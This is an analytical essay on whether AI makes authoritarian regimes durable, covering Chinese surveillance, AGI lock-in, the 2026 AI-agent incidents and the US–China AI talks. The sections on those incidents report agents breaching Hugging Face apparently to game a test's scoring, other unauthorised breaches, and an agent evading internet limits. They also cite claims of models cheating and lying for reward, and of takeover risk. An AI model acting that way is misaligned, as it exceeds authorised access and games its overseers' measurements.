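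### Facial recognition and protest in China

A ruler may not need to know what people think if he can stop them from acting on it. The most careful evidence on this comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They used news reports to count 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. They then searched about 3 million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by police and other security agencies.

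Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit below the province, rose by one standard deviation (about 18 episodes in a quarter), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Because something else, such as a booming local economy, could have caused both, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict, and found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. Departments that bought more AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

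It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where people protest most. Beraja and colleagues got around this by studying weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brought less in places that already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect well-run local governments.

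The statistical evidence for the one-quarter estimate is moderate, passing the usual 5% test in some versions of the analysis and narrowly missing it in others. The police also chose where to buy AI, so places with a lot of it may differ from others in ways that the checks missed. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data end before the 2022 protests, so the study shows that AI can reduce ordinary local unrest but not how well it works in a national crisis.

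The purchases also benefited the suppliers. Within two years of winning a first contract from a police force that had recently faced unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including software for private customers, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore paid for better AI, which could make repression more effective in China and elsewhere.

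### How AI could remove the causes of regime change

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Past regimes fell for reasons that AGI might remove.

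| Past cause of change | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death of leaders | Successors changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that are lost |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A ruler with overwhelming power can keep new technology from helping rivals |
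| Internal revolt | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI replaces the soldiers |

Such an institution would have to do three things, the first of which is to preserve its goals. Until now, people could pass on their goals only through memory and writing. We can read the Bible, for example, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about a new technology. A stored AI system could answer such questions, and error correction would keep the copy accurate. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million times.

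The institution would also have to carry out its goals faithfully. An AI system that keeps learning might slowly develop different goals. To prevent this, the institution could regularly restore its systems to their original state, or run an unchanged copy to judge a difficult decision. It could even forbid any reasoning that might lead its systems to doubt their goals.

Finally, it would have to prevent disruption. If it already dominated the world, it could store copies of everything it needed in many places. It would then need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space.

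Removing one cause of a regime's fall extends its life far less than removing all of them. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance each year of falling to each of foreign enemies, a succession crisis and social change, and a 2% chance of falling to an internal revolt. Its total risk is about 5% a year, so it lasts 20 years on average. If AI removes the risk of revolt, the regime lasts about 33 years. If only one of the 1% risks is left, it lasts 100. To last a million years, it would have to reduce the total risk to one in a million a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that ending ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, perhaps because most of the other dangers would remain.

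### What the lock-in argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be possible, and say much less about how likely it is. Even the claim of possibility depends on several assumptions:

- Developers can make AI reliably loyal. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody can do this yet, but think a dominant institution could take its time and use slow, expensive methods. If the problem goes unsolved, they expect AI systems with goals of their own to take over, which would not restore ordinary politics.
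- The goals stay the same. This is the part they are least sure of. Copies can outvote a random error but not one that they all share.
- One institution dominates the world. They suppose that most of the great powers agree to create it. The powers would have to settle whose goals it served, and any state that expected to lose out would have a reason to resist before it was too late.
- AI replaces the people a regime relies on. That is far from true today. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* stresses that China's control still rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. In Iran, AI cameras that looked for women without headscarves did not prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by having its forces and foreign militias fire on crowds, with a death toll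 that may have passed 30,000.
- Somebody wants it. Many rulers have wanted their order to last for ever, but most people might refuse to build anything that they could not later change.

Finnveden and colleagues answer the last point partly by arguing that a small yearly chance adds up over time. If some group has a 0.1% chance of locking in its values each year, the chance that this happens within a thousand years is 63%. This assumes that the yearly chance does not fall as people learn to guard against it. They also note that lock-in need not happen all at once. A ruler might first secure only a few decades of stability, then use that time to extend it.

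The Iranian regime survived because enough armed men obeyed it. If they had refused, as soldiers have in other revolutions, cameras would not have kept it in power. Current regimes are still far from lock-in because they depend on such men, and loyal AI would matter so much because it could replace them.

### Quiet years and large errors

The arguments for brittleness and durability can both be right, because AI could suppress small protests while making the rare large crisis worse. In the model below, grievances grow by 1 unit a year. When they reach a certain level, people protest, and if the regime survives, it makes concessions that reduce grievances to zero.

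| Situation | Level at which people protest | Largest protest the regime can survive | What happens over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 8 | 30 small protests, and the regime survives |
| AI deters protest | 10 | 8 | Nine quiet years, then collapse in year 10 |
| AI deters protest and replaces soldiers | 10 | 12 | Six large protests, and the regime survives |

In both cases with AI, there are no protests in the first nine years, so counting protests in that period would not distinguish the regime that later falls from the one that lasts. The findings of Beraja and colleagues fit either case, since both views predict fewer small protests.

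The middle row assumes that the ruler learns nothing while no one is protesting. If he uses AI to discover complaints and deal with them early, as some rulers do with secret polls, grievances may never reach 10. But small protests also give him information, and if he suppresses them, he has to rely more on sources that people know he is watching.

The ruler himself can also make large errors. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper, presents a model in which repression makes an immediate revolt less likely but gives the ruler more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and they are more likely to let him make a disastrous mistake. The paper's historical examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward. With an AI adviser that was both loyal and competent, he would not have to choose between the two. But if its developers feared him, they might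 train it to agree with him.

Loyal machines would protect a ruler from his people better than from his own mistakes. If his soldiers are machines that can't change sides, a revolt he failed to foresee may not remove him. A lost war, an epidemic or a failed harvest could still ruin him, and locking in his beliefs would make his mistakes harder to correct. Finnveden and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting for example that an institution that halted technological progress to protect its goals might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

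### Evidence that would favour each view

A few more years without a collapse would be only weak evidence that AI makes authoritarian rule more durable. Suppose the chance of collapse each year is 3% if AI makes such rule brittle and 1% if AI makes it durable. The chance of ten years without a collapse is then 74% in the first case and 90% in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should, after those ten years, put the probability of durability at only about 55%.

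The size of protests is better evidence than their number of whether AI makes regimes brittle or durable, because protests should become rarer in either case. If AI makes regimes brittle, the places with the most surveillance should have fewer but larger protests, and leaders should reverse policies suddenly after events their systems failed to predict. If AI makes regimes durable, protests should also become smaller, and new leaders should take over without changing much.

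If China's security spending and police numbers fell for years while control stayed as tight, that would also suggest that AI was replacing the people who might one day refuse an order. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced this cost. Beraja and colleagues found a drop in police hiring, which is slight evidence that AI is replacing police.

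### When durability is the harm

For people who live under a cruel regime, its survival may be worse than its collapse, although people who study stability usually treat collapse as the outcome to prevent. In the calculation above, removing all but one of the causes of the regime's fall lengthened its average life from 20 years to 100, which could mean that several generations never live under any other government. The tools that help a regime withstand shocks would also help it resist reform. Anyone who supports Bostrom's proposal for preventive policing, or wants safeguards against a small group seizing power, has to consider how long a bad government could last with such tools.

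The collapse of an authoritarian regime doesn't always improve matters. Farrell notes that the fall of a dictator often fails to bring democracy, as the Arab Spring showed, and the collapse of a state with nuclear weapons could endanger people far beyond its borders. Some durability is also worth having. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect basic rights permanently, or to design institutions that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, can change. But this would require many of the same techniques as building a permanent dictatorship, so much would depend on who was in charge when the techniques became available.

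Other governments can choose which kinds of information they help a dictator get. Accurate evidence about a rival's armed forces can prevent a war, as in the bargaining model, without helping him identify disloyal citizens. Democracies can therefore share satellite evidence with an authoritarian rival, or agree to mutual inspections, while refusing to sell it facial-recognition systems. This distinction is harder to maintain with general-purpose models, because the same model can analyse photographs of missile bases and of crowds.

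## The 2026 agent incidents and US–China talks as a worked case

Several times in 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. AI companies paused some of their work, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. These events are a good test of how fast information travels after an incident, and of whether the promises that follow give anyone a reason to hold back. They can't show whether AI makes societies unstable, because no institution broke down.

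### Who knew what, and when

In the best-documented incident, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins. It lasts until 13 July | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | 9 |
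| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 46 |

OpenAI was running the test, so it was in the best position to notice what its agents were doing. Yet the victim disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Findings about motive depend on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which outsiders can read only with the developer's permission. Before 26 August, the public had no independent account of this kind.

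According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had presumably seen the reports' main findings before publication, but legislators, customers and rival companies had only two days to read them before the training resumed and eight before the rollout.

The delay was longer in Australia. An AI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. Unless officials had noticed the access themselves, they could not look for damage or fix the weakness in the meantime. If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 84 days.

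The right remedy depends on what caused the 84-day delay. If the developer needed 80 days to notice what its agent had done, a 24-hour reporting rule like the one in public health would have cut the delay only to 81 days, and better monitoring of agents would have helped much more. If the developer noticed after ten days, the same rule would have cut the delay to 11.

Anthropic was also slow to disclose incidents. On 30 July, it said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months after it happened. The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and one disclosure may have led another company to search its own records. If so, the series of reports that summer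 partly reflects closer searching and can't show that incidents were becoming more common.

### Whether the pauses reassured rivals

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

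A pause can reassure a rival, but only if a company that planned to race would be unlikely to pause too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that OpenAI will show restraint in the long run. A company that plans restraint would certainly pause after such an attack. One that plans to race might pause 60% of the time, because it also has to repair its security. The pause then raises the rival's estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.63, which is still below the 2/3 threshold in the stag hunt.

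OpenAI gave up more in its second pause. In September, it said it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do. If only 30% of companies that planned to race would give up that much, the rival's estimate rises to 0.77, which is enough.

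However, OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company whose agents caused the incidents also decides when training can resume. The reason for the pause was also unclear to outsiders. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

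### Restraint by a whole industry

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for measures broader than pauses by single companies. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

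OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (News, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported a more controlled pace. Such public declarations have some value in a stag hunt. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

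One company that may not hold back can sharply lower the chance that all of them do. Suppose restraint is worthwhile for a company only if all four of its main rivals also hold back. If each rival independently has a 0.9 chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, just below the threshold. If one rival's chance is only 0.5, the combined chance falls to about 0.36. The danger is smaller if the doubtful company is far behind the leaders, because the others can ignore it for a while.

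Evaluators inside the companies could raise these estimates by reporting whether a company was really holding back. They would need the right to report their findings outside the company, which METR did not fully have when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But reporting alone would impose no penalty, so it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could catch careless testing, and they offer some reassurance if the auditors can publish bad news, but they don't limit how fast a company trains its next model. Trump called the accord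 "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

A law could add a penalty. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. A company that wants to hold back if its rivals do has good reason to ask for such rules, and a large company may also welcome them because small competitors find them harder to afford.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments had begun to discuss AI before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, during Trump's visit to China, the leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

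Anthropic's Mythos model gave China a reason to want talks. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Chinese officials first dismissed the model as hype or a pretext for restricting their access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese networks exposed.

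Paul Triolo, also writing in the forum, suggested that Washington consider including China in defensive uses of such models. Including China would reduce the harm to it if the United States raced ahead, which makes restraint less risky in a stag hunt. But a government could use the same access to prepare attacks.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists both, along with tariff cuts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts thought the new working groups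 could help keep disputes from escalating.

Linking AI to trade gives the talks a possible means of enforcement, because either side could punish a broken AI promise by withdrawing a tariff cut. But a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks when relations are bad, which is when a warning channel is most useful. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

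On 10 November, before the leaders met again, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one, it covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, only the launch of a "major military operation". The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines, including some that could start a war.

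BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) went further and reported an agreement on minimum safeguards. The phrase comes from Trump's NBC interview on the day of the meeting. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, Trump said he and Xi agreed it was good to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

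The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither such safeguards nor an agreement on military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
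| Minimum safeguards | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Trump | Not mentioned |

Only the first two rows are commitments that both governments have confirmed. The third could still reassure each side if both repeated it in the same words, but it would be very hard to verify. The same weapon can wait for a person's approval during an inspection and act alone in a war. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would also technically count as a human taking part.

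In a speech on the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His statement doesn't strictly contradict what he told NBC, since each country could adopt its own safeguards, but it gives Chinese officials little reason to expect American restraint. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting.

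Military talks have also moved slowly. In September, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, described slow progress and differing views within the American administration. But officers from both countries met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time in a year.

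### What silence on the channel would mean

The incident channel is meant to prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the governments have not said what they would report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither announcement defines an incident.

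The channel also depends on how quickly each government learns what its own companies' agents have done. Suppose Chinese officials discover that AI agents from the United States have broken into a power company, and they think there is a 30% chance that the American government ordered it. Washington will call as soon as it knows about the break-in if it was an accident, but will stay silent if it was deliberate.

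| Chance that Washington learns of an accident in time to call | Chance that the attack was deliberate, if no call comes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 32% |

If OpenAI needs nine days to recognise its own agents, the bottom row is closer to the truth, and silence is very weak evidence of an attack. Officials in Beijing might instead assume the top row and treat an innocent silence as near proof of one. Rules that make companies report quickly to their own government would make the channel more reliable. Until such rules exist, the two governments could at least tell each other how long they usually take to identify the source of an incident.

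### Chip controls as a penalty

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

These chip controls harm China whether or not it holds back, so they don't enforce restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 4. If the controls lower China's payoff by 2 in either case, racing is worth 3 and restraint 2, so racing is still better. If the United States offered to lift the controls in return for verified restraint, racing would be worth 3 and restraint 4, so China would do better to hold back.

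The controls may still make it safer for the United States to hold back, by giving it more time to respond if China doesn't. It could use that time to test its models more carefully. But Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, which he sees as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and taking longer to test would reduce that lead.

### Whether to slow down now

Paul Christiano argued for a slowdown in the Hinton Lectures in November, which were published with an introduction by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Christiano co-invented a method that made ChatGPT possible, used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years. If companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would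 put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%.

He argues that companies train AI by rewarding high scores, and that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Wiblin says in his summary of the lectures that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would. Christiano thinks we should probably slow down now, until we have the security and institutions to stop later, when stopping may matter most.

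He accepts that his numbers are subjective, since there is no model or record of similar events to calculate them from. The attack also lacked two important features of a takeover: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles, and they did not aim for full control. METR's finding about their motive fits this. The attack is therefore good evidence that many agents can cooperate in something their developer never intended, but much weaker evidence that they would try to seize power.

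The main objection is that a slowdown would give China the lead. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". In November, he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. If a single race decides the winner permanently, the side that holds back may never recover.

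How much of its lead a country loses by slowing down depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how large the lead is. If the United States is six months ahead, a two-week pause uses up about 8% of its lead, while a slowdown that sets it back six months uses up all of it. Bessent himself thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, which suggests that the United States could pause briefly and stay ahead. However, a lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models, and Anthropic has said that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Anthropic's Fable 5.

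Trump also claimed that China has no guardrails (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). That is an exaggeration, since the Chinese government makes companies censor their models, and Lee expects it to pursue new safety rules along with faster deployment. But censorship doesn't stop a model from escaping its developer's control, and written rules don't show how careful Chinese developers are.

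The two sides of this argument are partly describing different games. Suppose racing carries a chance *c* of losing control of AI, and that outcome is worth nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5(1 − *c*) instead of 5. Once *c* is above 0.2, this is less than the 4 from joint restraint, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and reassurance could be enough to make both sides hold back. At Christiano's coin flip, *c* is 0.5 and racing is worth only 2.5. In September, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". If he is right, *c* is zero and only a penalty would make restraint worthwhile.

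A country that slowed down alone would still suffer if its rival lost control of AI. For both to slow down, each government would have to believe that the risk was high and know that the other believed it too. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help, because the two countries could run the same tests on their own models and compare the results. Each would still have a reason to exaggerate the danger to make the other slow down, so the results would be more convincing if the other side's testers could repeat them.
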